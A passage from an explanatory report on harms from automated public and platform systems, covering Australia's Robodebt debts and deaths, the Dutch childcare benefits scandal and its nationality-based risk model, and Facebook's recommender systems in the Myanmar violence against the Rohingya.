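One person could have several refundable debts, so there were more debts than people. The Prime Minister of Australia's July 2023 statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, refers to more than 500,000 "victims", and Eureka Street attributes the more exact figure of 526,000 to the Royal Commission. The court's count of 433,000 appears to leave out people whose averaged debts were later recalculated from payslips, and the larger count may include them.

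Estimates of the total debts differ only slightly. A Senate committee's 2022 report, *Accountability and justice*, estimated them at A$1.73 billion, the court put them at A$1.763 billion or more, and the Royal Commission gave A$1.751 billion. In the court's account, these debts include the roughly A$750 million that the government collected, so adding the two amounts would count that money twice.

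On average, the government demanded about A$4,100 from each of the 433,000 people and took about A$2,000 from each who paid. The average demand equalled more than seven fortnightly payments of the A$550 benefit in the example. Some demands were much larger. Katherine Prygodicz, who gave her name to the class action, had twice faced a demand for more than A$14,000, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

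Some of the 433,000 people had probably received too much, but the government could not lawfully demand the debts on the evidence it had. It eventually canceled or refunded the averaged debts without first establishing what each person owed, so the number who owed nothing is probably unknowable. That number matters less to the question of harm than it might seem, because a demand for A$4,000 was much the same shock to someone who owed A$300 as to someone who owed nothing.

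### Distress and deaths

Refunds did not undo the scheme's other effects. In 2021, 680 members of the class action filed objections to the settlement, and the Federal Court of Australia noted that many described hardship, anxiety, thoughts of suicide and shame at being treated as "welfare cheats". People who write to a court are unlikely to be typical, so the objections are better evidence of what kinds of harm occurred than of how common each was.

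The Royal Commission heard from two mothers who believed that Robodebt had contributed to their sons' suicides. It knew of another death that appeared to have resulted from a letter in 2017. RNZ (2023) reports that the commission found at least three known suicides, and the commission was confident that there had been others.

Rhys Cauzzo was 28 when he died in January 2017, while Centrelink was pursuing him for debts. Eighteen months earlier, Centrelink had found that he had a permanent psychiatric disorder, but, as The New Daily reported, nobody had put a note on his file. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, wrote to Cauzzo's mother that the department had handled the case "appropriately, professionally and sensitively". The commission found that this claim was wrong, according to Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*. By July 2017 Tudge knew of at least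 two suicides in which families had identified the scheme as a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review. He has rejected the finding that he was indifferent.

A much larger figure, 2,030 deaths, circulates on social media. It comes from the department's answer to a senator's question in 2018 and is the number of people who received a letter between July 2016 and October 2018 about a discrepancy in their income and later died from any cause. McCutchan explains in *No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths* that the department had sent 925,000 of these letters and kept no record of why people died. Only 812 of those who died had gone on to receive a debt notice.

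Some deaths are inevitable in a group this large. If one person in 1,000 died each year, for instance, a group of 900,000 would have about 900 deaths a year even without Robodebt. Jane Pirkis, who directs the Centre for Mental Health at the University of Melbourne, told McCutchan that Australia had about 6,500 suicides over the same period. She thought Robodebt was unlikely to have caused almost a third of them, but she did not doubt that it had led to some.

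The 2,030 deaths are not an upper limit either, because the count stopped a year before the scheme did. Estimating how many deaths the scheme caused would require comparing the death rate of people who received letters with that of similar people who did not. Pirkis knew of no such analysis, and the Royal Commission doubted that anyone could collect reliable numbers.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) has since referred to "many documented cases" of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt. He approved a new category of claimant for people who developed a psychiatric illness because someone close to them died. Claimants must show that the debt materially contributed to the death, so the assessments may produce a better minimum count of these deaths, although only among families who came forward.

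### The warnings that failed to stop it

Government lawyers identified the central problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, raised the idea with the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. Lawyers at Social Services replied that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. Separate policy advice was that debts calculated this way might be wrong.

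In February 2015 officials informed the ministers of both departments that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, agreed on February 20 that officials should develop it further. By March 3 the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. Its drafters did not mention averaging and wrote, falsely, that the method of assessing income would not change. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had failed to ask the obvious question of why the legal position had apparently reversed.

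Accounts of plainly mistaken debts began to appear within about three months of the full launch, and they filled newspapers and social media in December 2016 and January 2017. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organizations, wrote to the minister in December explaining why averaging gave wrong results. Holmes concluded that the government should have abandoned the scheme or changed it drastically then. Instead, ministers insisted that nothing had changed and attacked their critics. She found that Tudge had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

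The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services gave him a new legal opinion that allowed averaging "as a last resort" but cited no legislation or case law. When he asked for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 opinion and said the process had since changed to let people correct the tax office's figures, but the plan had always included that step.

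The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) criticizes the system's usability and transparency and the department's planning and testing. But Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) reports that the Ombudsman also found the system "capable of accurately calculating the debt". The arithmetic was accurate, but dividing an annual income of A$26,000 by 26 does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Ministers and officials later cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Ombudsman raised the legal question again in 2018, but the department persuaded him to leave it out of his next report.

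Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn decisions about benefits. Several of its members ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal for a ruling on the legal question, but it chose to comply in each case and keep averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its lower-level decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily find out that people were winning.

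One of these rulings and an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, led Social Services to ask the law firm Clayton Utz for advice in 2018. In a draft delivered that August, the firm concluded that the law did not permit averaging. Officials never had the draft finalised and did not act on it, and the scheme ran for another 15 months.

These failures also did institutional harm. Officials misled or disregarded Cabinet, the Ombudsman and the tribunal, which were all supposed to catch unlawful conduct by a department. The scheme caused a loss of trust that refunds could not repair. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report, concluded that Robodebt had made many people less willing to trust and deal with government services.

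### Court orders, refunds and compensation

Two people took the government to the Federal Court in 2019, finally forcing it to address whether averaging income could prove a debt. In the first case, Masterton, government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish the applicant's debt. The department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling on averaging. But it also asked for an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September that averaged income could not prove a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income.

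The government then settled the second case, Amato, and the court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On November 19, 2019, shortly before the settlement became official, the government announced it would stop raising debts from tax data alone. The class action began the same day.

In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the claim that it had unjustly enriched itself. The government then promised to refund what people had paid on debts calculated by income averaging and to cancel the rest. It settled the class action in November 2020, and Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021, calling Robodebt "a massive failure of public administration". The settlement added A$112 million to the refunds, including legal costs.

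The settlement payments worked roughly like interest on the money people had been without, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*. More than half the recipients got less than A$300, and a quarter got less than A$50 (Money magazine, *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*).

Murphy saw little evidence that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to explain it as an enormous blunder. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which reported on July 7, made public thousands of documents that bore on this question, including many that the victims' lawyers had never seen. It also made 57 recommendations, including that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them, and that it publish the rules and algorithms behind such decisions so that independent experts could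 examine them.

Two members of the class action used the new documents to challenge the 2021 settlement. They wanted to argue misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew or recklessly disregarded that their actions were unlawful and likely to cause harm. The government agreed to a new settlement in 2025, before a court had ruled on that claim.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission separately investigated six people Holmes had referred to it. In March 2026 it found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services while officials were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because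 some of its key evidence would not be admissible in a criminal trial and the rest was insufficient.

On June 23, 2026, Beach approved the new settlement, which provides up to A$475 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. A litigation funder receives A$35 million of the compensation. People whose money the government took can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving further loss. Those who paid nothing, or who had owed at least as much as they paid, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Claimants can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness and up to A$20,000 for distress and similar losses, among other things.

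*Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (SBS News, 2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered and puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That total matches the sum of the A$1.763 billion in debts and the two settlements. If SBS News calculated it this way, about A$1 billion of it is money that the government never collected and had no right to demand. Refunds and settlements come to about A$1.4 billion, more than half of which is the victims' own money being returned to them.

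Parliament passed a law in September 2026 to stop the compensation from reducing people's benefits. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Payments for individually assessed claims, including those from bereaved relatives, should start in mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme began.

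## What harm did the Dutch childcare benefits scandal do, and what part did the algorithm play?

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, or *toeslagenaffaire*, the tax authority wrongly pursued parents who had received help with childcare costs. For more than a decade it reclaimed whole years of benefits over small mistakes, and it treated many parents as fraudsters on little or no evidence. The government has recognized about 44,000 parents as victims, although a newspaper investigation suggests that almost half of them were not victims.

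Robodebt's debts came from one faulty calculation, but the Dutch scandal had several causes. The best known abroad is a risk-scoring model that ranked applications by how likely they were to contain errors. It discriminated against foreign parents but probably selected only a minority of the victims.

### How a small mistake became a large debt

The Netherlands introduced its childcare benefit in 2005 for parents who work or study and use registered childcare. The government pays part of the cost, depending on the parents' income, and parents pay the rest. The government's share ranged from 33.3% for high earners to as much as 96% for low earners, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a report on the scandal and its algorithm.

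The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and calculates the correct amount afterwards, so a parent who earned more than expected has to return the difference. During the scandal, however, it often reclaimed the entire benefit. A missing signature on the childcare contract was enough reason to do this, as was a late or incomplete payment of the parent's share of the childcare costs.

Suppose childcare costs €15,000 a year and a mother qualifies for a benefit that covers 90% of it, or €13,500. Each month she receives €1,125 and passes it on to the childcare center, together with €125 of her own. She misses two of the €125 payments, so the center gets €14,750 that year instead of €15,000.

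| | Counting what she actually paid | Reclaiming the whole year |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare costs that count | €14,750 | €0 |
| Benefit due | €13,275 | €0 |
| Benefit received | €13,500 | €13,500 |
| **Debt** | **€225** | **€13,500** |

Her mistake was worth €225, but the tax authority would demand €13,500, 60 times as much. If she had made the same mistake three years in a row, she would owe €40,500. She could not simply hand the money back, because it had gone to the childcare center. Poorer parents generally faced larger debts, since they had received larger benefits.

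The tax authority's collection rules made these debts harder to repay. It automatically recorded a finding of deliberate intent or gross negligence against any parent it had labeled a fraudster who had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000 in total. Parents with that finding could not repay in installments. Amnesty International reports that officials used the €3,000 threshold only to process thousands of payment-plan requests faster. A parent whose debt was wrongly inflated from €225 to €13,500 could therefore lose the right to repay in installments because of the inflated amount.

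### The strict rule, the group investigations and the blacklist

A strict recovery rule, not an algorithm, turned €225 into a debt of €13,500. The rule set the size of the debt regardless of how a family had come to the tax authority's attention. The tax authority believed that the law required it to reclaim the full amount, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this reading for years. In October 2019 the court reversed itself and ruled that officials could consider whether a full recovery was proportionate. It later apologized for having taken so long.

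Many families came to the tax authority's attention through group investigations. In 2013, after reports that Bulgarian gangs had been claiming Dutch benefits, the authority set up a team to pursue childminding agencies and other intermediaries that it suspected of organizing fraud. It sometimes stopped the benefits of an agency's clients without establishing that each client had done something wrong. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticized the authority's treatment of 232 such families as disproportionately harsh.

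Officials also searched their databases by nationality. The most detailed account is Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), a decision by the Dutch data protection authority to fine the finance minister. From July 2013 the tax authority regularly counted applications by nationality without any specific suspicion. In 2014 it followed up one fraud alert by requesting information on all 6,074 Ghanaian nationals who had applied for childcare benefits. The alert concerned 120 to 150 people, according to Amnesty International.

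The regulator found no evidence in these search results that nationality helped detect organized fraud. Officials used software to run the searches, but they decided which nationality to search for, and the results went into a spreadsheet.

The fraud blacklist was a separate database, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). Between November 2013 and February 2020, the tax authority used it to record suspected and proven fraud and requests for information from other agencies. It held data on at least 244,273 people and 30,000 businesses. Many of them had nothing to do with childcare benefits, because the list also covered taxes. Officials consulted it when deciding whether to impose penalties on people with tax or benefit debts and when designing risk models. The data protection authority fined the minister €3.7 million over the blacklist in 2022.

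### How the risk-scoring model worked

The tax authority introduced its risk-scoring model for childcare benefits in 2013. Robodebt's software applied a fixed formula, but this model learned from data. It worked roughly like this:

1. Developers compared past applications that officials had judged correct with ones they had judged incorrect, to find features that distinguished the two.
2. Each month the model assessed all new applications and changes against several dozen indicators, such as the number of children. Each indicator could add points to an application's risk score.
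3. The 100 applications with the highest scores went to officials for a manual check, while low-risk applications received automatic approval.
4. An official reviewed each selected application without knowing why it had scored highly, and could ask for more evidence or label the parent a fraudster.

Amnesty International says the tax authority suspended a family's payments as soon as the model selected the family for a check, so even a check that found nothing wrong could leave them short of money. Parents who asked which documents were missing often got no answer.

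From at least March 2016 until October 2018, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Not having it could raise the applicant's score in combination with other indicators. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it treated people with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch. In the nationality searches, by contrast, a Dutch citizen who was also Ghanaian could come under suspicion for being Ghanaian.

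The finance minister told the regulator that the indicator was based on findings from earlier checks. This is a weak justification if officials had been checking foreigners more closely, because they would have found more of the foreigners' mistakes. The minister accepted that the indicator had no proper objective basis.

Nationality was somewhat relevant, because foreign parents need lawful residence to qualify. But the regulator pointed out that the model could instead have used an indicator of whether applicants met the residence rules. Counting every foreigner as a higher risk penalized even those who plainly qualified, such as an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality.

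Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the indicator was both unlawful and discriminatory. Its fine of €2.75 million had three parts:

- €1 million for using nationality in the model;
- €1 million for using nationality to look for organized fraud;
- €750,000 for keeping records of Dutch citizens' other nationalities without needing them.

The regulator increased the fines partly because the tax authority had misled it. In July 2017 the head of the tax authority said that it did not use nationality to select childcare benefit applicants for extra checks. The model was using nationality at the time, and the tax authority didn't correct the statement until April 2019.

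Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* goes further than the regulator and calls the model racial profiling. The government objected that asking whether someone is a Dutch citizen is not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. The objection is weak because the model gave people higher scores for being foreigners, even if it didn't use their specific nationality. Amnesty also criticizes the secrecy of the scores, which left parents unable to challenge them and officials unable to explain them. It calls for a ban on self-learning algorithms in government decisions that have legal effects or a major impact on people.

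### How many victims can be traced to the model?

Nobody knows how many victims the model selected, but the regulator's description allows a rough upper limit. If the model selected 100 applications a month from the start of 2013 to the end of 2019, it selected 8,400. Even if every selection had harmed a different innocent family, that would be about 19% of the 44,000 recognized victims, or 35% if only 24,000 of them were really victims. The model would have made about 3,100 of these selections in the 31 months when it is known to have used nationality.

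The real number is probably well below 8,400, because some of the selected applications contained serious errors and the model may have selected some families more than once. But the limit would be too low if the model selected more than 100 applications a month in some years. It also leaves out any indirect effects, such as an official becoming suspicious of a childminding agency after checking one of its clients.

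These figures are hard to reconcile with some popular accounts. Amnesty International's press release *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes racial profiling in the algorithm's design and says that the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of people "as a result". The report itself, however, calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal and does not attribute all the harm to it.

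The regulator also estimated in its decision that the violations affected hundreds of thousands of people to some degree, and possibly more than a million. That estimate covers everyone whose nationality data the tax authority handled unlawfully, and most of them never faced a false accusation or a large debt.

### Debts, lost homes and children in care

*Xenophobic Machines* describes the harm to families, drawing on a parliamentary investigation and news reports. Many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Some went bankrupt, lost their jobs, or lost their homes because they could no longer pay the rent or mortgage. Others became ill or divorced. People with low incomes or an immigrant background were more likely to be victims.

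A court case in The Hague shows how severe the harm could be, though the court said the case was exceptional even within the scandal. Van Arendonk (2026) reports in *Rechter oordeelt* that over eight years the tax authority reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from one mother, who lost her home twice. The authority recovered part of the money by reducing her other benefits, including those for rent and health insurance. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* dates the first recovery to 2007, six years before the risk-scoring model existed.

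Her three children sued as well, and the court published its ruling on November 25, 2026. The State had already accepted liability toward the mother but argued that this did not entitle the children to damages. The court agreed that the benefits rules protect the parent who applies, not the children. But it held the State liable to the children because the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires officials to consider children's interests, and officials could have foreseen that taking so much money for so long would put the family in serious financial trouble.

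The court has not yet decided how much the children should receive, partly because other problems in the family may also have harmed them. It urged both sides to settle and stressed that the ruling does not make the State liable to every victim's children. On December 3, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government in parliament about the ruling (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

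The number of children taken into care because of the scandal is harder to determine. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 2,000 children of recognized victims who had been in care at some point between 2015 and 2022. That number includes children the authorities would have taken into care anyway, so in 2022 the office compared victims' families with families that had similar incomes and household circumstances. Victims' families faced child protection measures more often than families in general, but not measurably more often than these similar families.

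This comparison is good evidence against the claim that the scandal caused most of the removals. It cannot rule out that the scandal caused some of them, because a few families in which debt was decisive might barely change the average. It also relied on the official list of victims, and if many parents on that list were not victims, including them would have made any effect look smaller.

The government had promised to review the files of all the child removals, but it has no plans to do so for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). The program spoke to a couple whose daughters, aged 12 and 13, had only recently come home from a foster family. The cabinet intends to apologize in January 2027 to victims' children who were placed in care (Nieuws.nl, *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari*, 2026).

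### The cabinet's resignation and two parliamentary inquiries

Warnings came years before the government acted. In 2016 and 2017, four public bodies, including the Court of Audit and the National Ombudsman, cautioned that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. Some of the tax authority's own lawyers also objected, including Sandra Palmen, who is now the state secretary in charge of compensating the victims.

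The scandal became widely known in 2018. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the treatment of parents an "unprecedented injustice", and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over it on January 15, 2021. The resignation had limited practical effect, because an election was due two months later and Rutte returned to office afterward.

In February 2024, a second, broader parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy since the 1990s concluded that parliament, the government and the courts had all failed to protect people, and warned that something similar could happen again. The courts' failure is a clear example of institutional harm, because parents who appealed got a hearing, but for years judges applied the same strict rule as the tax authority.

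According to NPO Radio 1's October 2026 interview *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*, the finance ministry had a data vault of sensitive documents that it never shared with the inquiry committee, and an independent investigation into this is under way.

### The disputed number of victims

In 2020 the government decided to compensate victims, and it soon promised each of them at least €30,000. It expected a few thousand victims, but by October 2026 about 70,000 people had come forward and it had recognized 44,000 of them.

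In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the parents recognized as victims were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarizes the investigation, which relied on seven people closely involved in the compensation scheme and on internal emails and memos.

The dispute is about "stop letters", which told parents that their benefits were about to end and gave them a chance to respond. The government treated a parent as a victim if the tax authority had stopped the benefit without sending this letter. According to NRC, officials warned from the start that many of these parents had received letters, and that the tax authority had records to prove it. Several state secretaries would not let staff use the records. The government's audit service examined the records in 2026 and found no reason to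 doubt their accuracy.

NRC's sources said that politicians and senior officials were afraid of seeming to treat parents unfairly a second time. The ministry did not explicitly deny the findings. It said that many people had assumed the letter records were incomplete, and that it would have to reassess every file to know how many parents it had wrongly compensated. It does not plan to find out how much it wrongly paid or reclaim the money, and those parents can still apply for additional damages, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026).

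If NRC is right, at most 24,000 of the recognized parents were victims, but that is not a reliable count of all victims. A letter in the records shows that the tax authority notified a parent, but not that the decision was fair or that anyone answered the parent's questions. Some of the 20,000 may have suffered in ways that NRC's sources did not consider. Other victims may never have applied, or may be among the roughly 26,000 applicants the government has not recognized.

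| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 70,000 | People who came forward as possible victims |
| 44,000 | Parents the government has recognized as victims |
| 24,000 or fewer | Recognized parents who were really victims, according to NRC's sources |
| 8,400 | Rough upper limit on applications the model selected from 2013 through 2019 |
| 244,273 | People known to have been on the fraud blacklist, many with no connection to childcare benefits |

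The scandal would still be very large with 24,000 victims, because the tax authority took thousands or tens of thousands of euros from many of these families and the effects lasted for years. But anyone who cites it as an example of large-scale harm should give a range for the number of victims, not just the official 44,000.

### Why the cost of repair is a poor measure of harm

The budget for compensating and supporting victims is heading toward €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1. The government has not spent all of this money, so the budget is not a measure of the harm.

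Some of the money also goes to people the scandal didn't harm. If 20,000 parents wrongly received the minimum of €30,000, those payments came to €600 million, or 5% of the budget. The total could be much higher, because many recognized parents can claim more. One family received almost €700,000 before a court found that, "with today's knowledge", they had not been victims (Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026)).

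Dividing the budget by the number of victims gives about €273,000 for each of 44,000 parents, but €500,000 each if only 24,000 were victims. Finding that fewer people were harmed would therefore make the harm to each of them look almost twice as large, although nothing about their experience had changed.

Repair costs can also understate harm. In the Hague case, two of the children received €8,000 each and the third €6,000 under a standard scheme for victims' children. Their mother got back almost €200,000 but had to use all of it to pay off debts. The payments did not recover either of the two homes the family had lost.

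Delays in compensating parents add to the cost and the harm. The government wants to finish by the end of 2027, and it has completed nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases (1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026* (2026)). But a foundation that handles many of the claims for additional damages was completing about 300 a month in September 2026 and needs to complete at least 675 a month to meet the deadline, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). NRC's reporting suggests that compensating people who were not victims has delayed help for those who were.

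How much a government spends on repair depends heavily on how generous and efficient it decides to be. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts against roughly ten times as many people as the Dutch government has recognized as victims. Its refunds and settlements come to about A$1.4 billion, less than a tenth of the Dutch budget for repair. Dutch families often faced much bigger debts, which explains some of the gap. But the Netherlands also chose to pay every recognized parent at least €30,000, while many Robodebt victims will receive a fixed A$1,750 on top of their refunds.

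## How far did Facebook's recommender systems contribute to the violence in Myanmar?

Starting on August 25, 2017, Myanmar's army attacked Rohingya villages across the north of Rakhine State, in the west of the country. Soldiers killed people, and most of the Rohingya living there fled to Bangladesh. This harm is far greater than in Australia and the Netherlands, where government agencies did most of their harm by demanding money. But the software's part in the violence is harder to establish. Robodebt's software calculated the false debts itself, whereas Facebook's recommender systems could contribute to a killing only by changing what people saw and, through that, what they did.

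Accounts of Facebook's role tend to run together four different claims:

1. **Hosting:** Facebook carried posts that incited hatred or violence against the Rohingya.
2. **Moderation:** the company failed to remove those posts.
3. **Amplification:** its recommender systems showed the posts to more people than would otherwise have seen them.
4. **Killing:** the extra exposure led to more killing than would otherwise have happened.

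Even if Facebook hosted incitement and failed to remove it, its recommender systems may have made no difference to the violence. A message board that listed every post in chronological order could also host incitement and fail to remove it.

### The scale of the violence

In November 2017 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières surveyed refugees in Bangladesh about deaths in their households. It estimated that at least 9,000 Rohingya had died in Myanmar between August 25 and September 24, and that violence had killed at least 6,700 of them, mostly by gunshot. The survey could not count families in which nobody had survived to reach Bangladesh, so the true death toll was probably higher.

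The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) calls 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate and puts the number of people who had fled to Bangladesh by August 2018 at nearly 725,000. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, accepted similar figures in its November 2026 judgment. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the court found that the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths and that the attackers had destroyed all or part of about 392 villages. Amos (2026) reports in *The Court Finally Said the Word* that roughly 1.2 million Rohingya still live in the camps around Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh.

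### Facebook's place in Myanmar's internet

Few people in Myanmar used the internet before 2014, when foreign phone companies entered the market and the price of a SIM card fell from hundreds of dollars to about $1.50. Many shops sold phones with Facebook already installed, and the UN mission wrote that for most users "Facebook is the Internet". By 2018 about 20 million of the country's 50 million people used Facebook, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook's Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018).

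This made Facebook unusually influential, because many users weren't in the habit of checking claims elsewhere. But the figure of 20 million is for the whole country, so it doesn't show how many of the soldiers and villagers who attacked the Rohingya used Facebook regularly. Northern Rakhine was also one of the poorest and least connected areas.

### How engagement-based ranking works

Facebook's main feed has more posts available for each user than the user will ever read, so software chooses which to put at the top. Engagement-based ranking makes that choice by predicting how users will react. In simplified form, it has four steps:

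1. The system gathers the posts a user could see, from friends, pages and groups.
2. For each post, it estimates the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on.
3. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen and adds up the results: score = (*w*₁ × *p*₁) + (*w*₂ × *p*₂) + …
4. It shows the posts with the highest scores first, and learns from what the user does next.

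The table compares two posts, using invented weights and probabilities.

| | Wedding photo | False rumor that Muslims will attack a temple |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like (weight 1) | 20% | 8% |
| Chance of a comment (weight 5) | 2% | 6% |
| Chance of a share (weight 10) | 1% | 5% |
| **Score** | **0.40** | **0.88** |

The rumor gets more than twice the score of the photo, although less than half as many people would like it. Rewarding comments and shares, which frightening posts attract, is enough to produce this result, even if the scoring doesn't favor hateful posts as such. A comment objecting to the rumor would count the same as one supporting it.

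Ranking also affects what people write. A page owner whose angriest posts get the largest audience has a reason to write more of them, even if nobody at Facebook wants that.

Two other features can spread hostile posts to people who don't follow the accounts that posted them. Facebook suggests groups based partly on what similar people have joined, so someone who joins one nationalist group may see suggestions for several more. Autoplay starts a video without a click, and when the video ends, Facebook offers another, which may come from a page the viewer has never heard of.

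Measuring amplification requires a comparison. If a post reached 500,000 people with ranking and would have reached 300,000 in a feed sorted by time, ranking added 200,000. Nobody has published such a comparison for Myanmar in 2017, so the evidence for amplification there is indirect.

### The army's pages and Facebook's moderators

The evidence that Facebook hosted incitement is very strong. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, which the UN set up to collect evidence of crimes there, studied posts from 43 pages between July and December 2017. Its *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) traces the military's role in spreading hatred through these pages. The study period began 55 days before August 25, when an armed group called the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army attacked police and army outposts and the army began its campaign. The posts therefore can't all have been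 a reaction to those attacks.

Myanmar's army used Facebook for years to spread propaganda and false stories through a covert operation with as many as 700 staff, according to New York Times reporting that Transcend discusses. Many of the army's pages hid their connection to it and appeared to be about entertainment or general news. Some incitement was more open. In January 2026, The Gambia's lawyers told the ICJ about a video of a soldier, posted on Facebook in August 2017, that they considered a clear encouragement of genocidal violence (UN News' *Myanmar's Rohingya people called 'Muslim dogs' before attacks, ICJ hears* (2026)).

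In August 2018, a year after the campaign began, Facebook banned 20 people and organizations, including the army's commander in chief, Min Aung Hlaing. The accounts and pages it removed that day had almost 12 million followers in total, though many people must have followed more than one. The army had evidently built a huge audience of people who had chosen to follow its pages, often without knowing who ran them. Even a feed sorted by time would have shown those followers the army's posts.

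The evidence of bad moderation is almost as strong. Reuters found in a 2018 investigation that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese. Also in 2015, David Madden, an entrepreneur who ran a technology center in Yangon, warned staff at Facebook's headquarters that the platform could play the part in Myanmar that radio had played in Rwanda's genocide.

Members of the UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar tested Facebook's moderation by reporting a post that called a human rights defender a national traitor for supposedly cooperating with them. Commenters on the post called for his death. The members reported it four times, and each time Facebook replied that it didn't violate the company's standards. They also emailed an official Facebook address and got no response. Facebook removed the post several weeks later, only after a contact at the company helped, and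 copies kept circulating (UN Human Rights Council, *Report of the detailed findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission*, 2018).

Facebook has largely accepted the charge. It commissioned an assessment from BSR, a business and sustainability consultancy, which carried it out from May to September 2018. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) states that Facebook paid for the work but BSR kept editorial control. Warofka (2018) responded for Facebook in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, agreeing that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people from using the platform to incite violence.

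Facebook (2018) also reported that it acted on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar for hate speech in the third quarter of 2018. It found 63% of them before any user reported them, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017. During the worst of the violence, the company therefore relied mostly on users to report hate speech in a language few of its moderators could read.

Facebook's account is mainly about misuse by others and its own slowness to react. BSR's *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018) similarly describes a minority of users who were trying to incite violence in a country where most people were still learning to judge information online. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a post on an international law blog, calls the assessment "anodyne" and disputes news reports that treated it as a confession. Neither Facebook's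 account nor the assessment does much to establish whether the recommender systems made the violence worse.

### Did ranking amplify the incitement?

The main case for amplification comes from Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), which draws on interviews with Rohingya refugees and on internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. It concludes that Facebook's algorithms "proactively amplified" incitement against the Rohingya and substantially increased the risk of mass violence. Opinio Juris' *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'* (2018) had already argued that removing accounts would not be enough while the platform's algorithms promoted hateful content.

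One of the documents Amnesty cites concerns Myanmar directly. It reports that a video featuring Ashin Wirathu, a monk known for preaching hatred of Muslims, got more than 70% of its views from "chaining", in which the platform offers another video to someone who has just watched one. Most of these viewers had not gone looking for Wirathu. This is the best direct evidence that Facebook's recommendations spread anti-Muslim material in Myanmar.

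However, the 70% is an upper limit on how much chaining increased the video's audience, because some of those viewers would have found it another way. The figure also covers only one video, and the document is from after the 2017 campaign. Facebook had banned Wirathu himself in January 2018.

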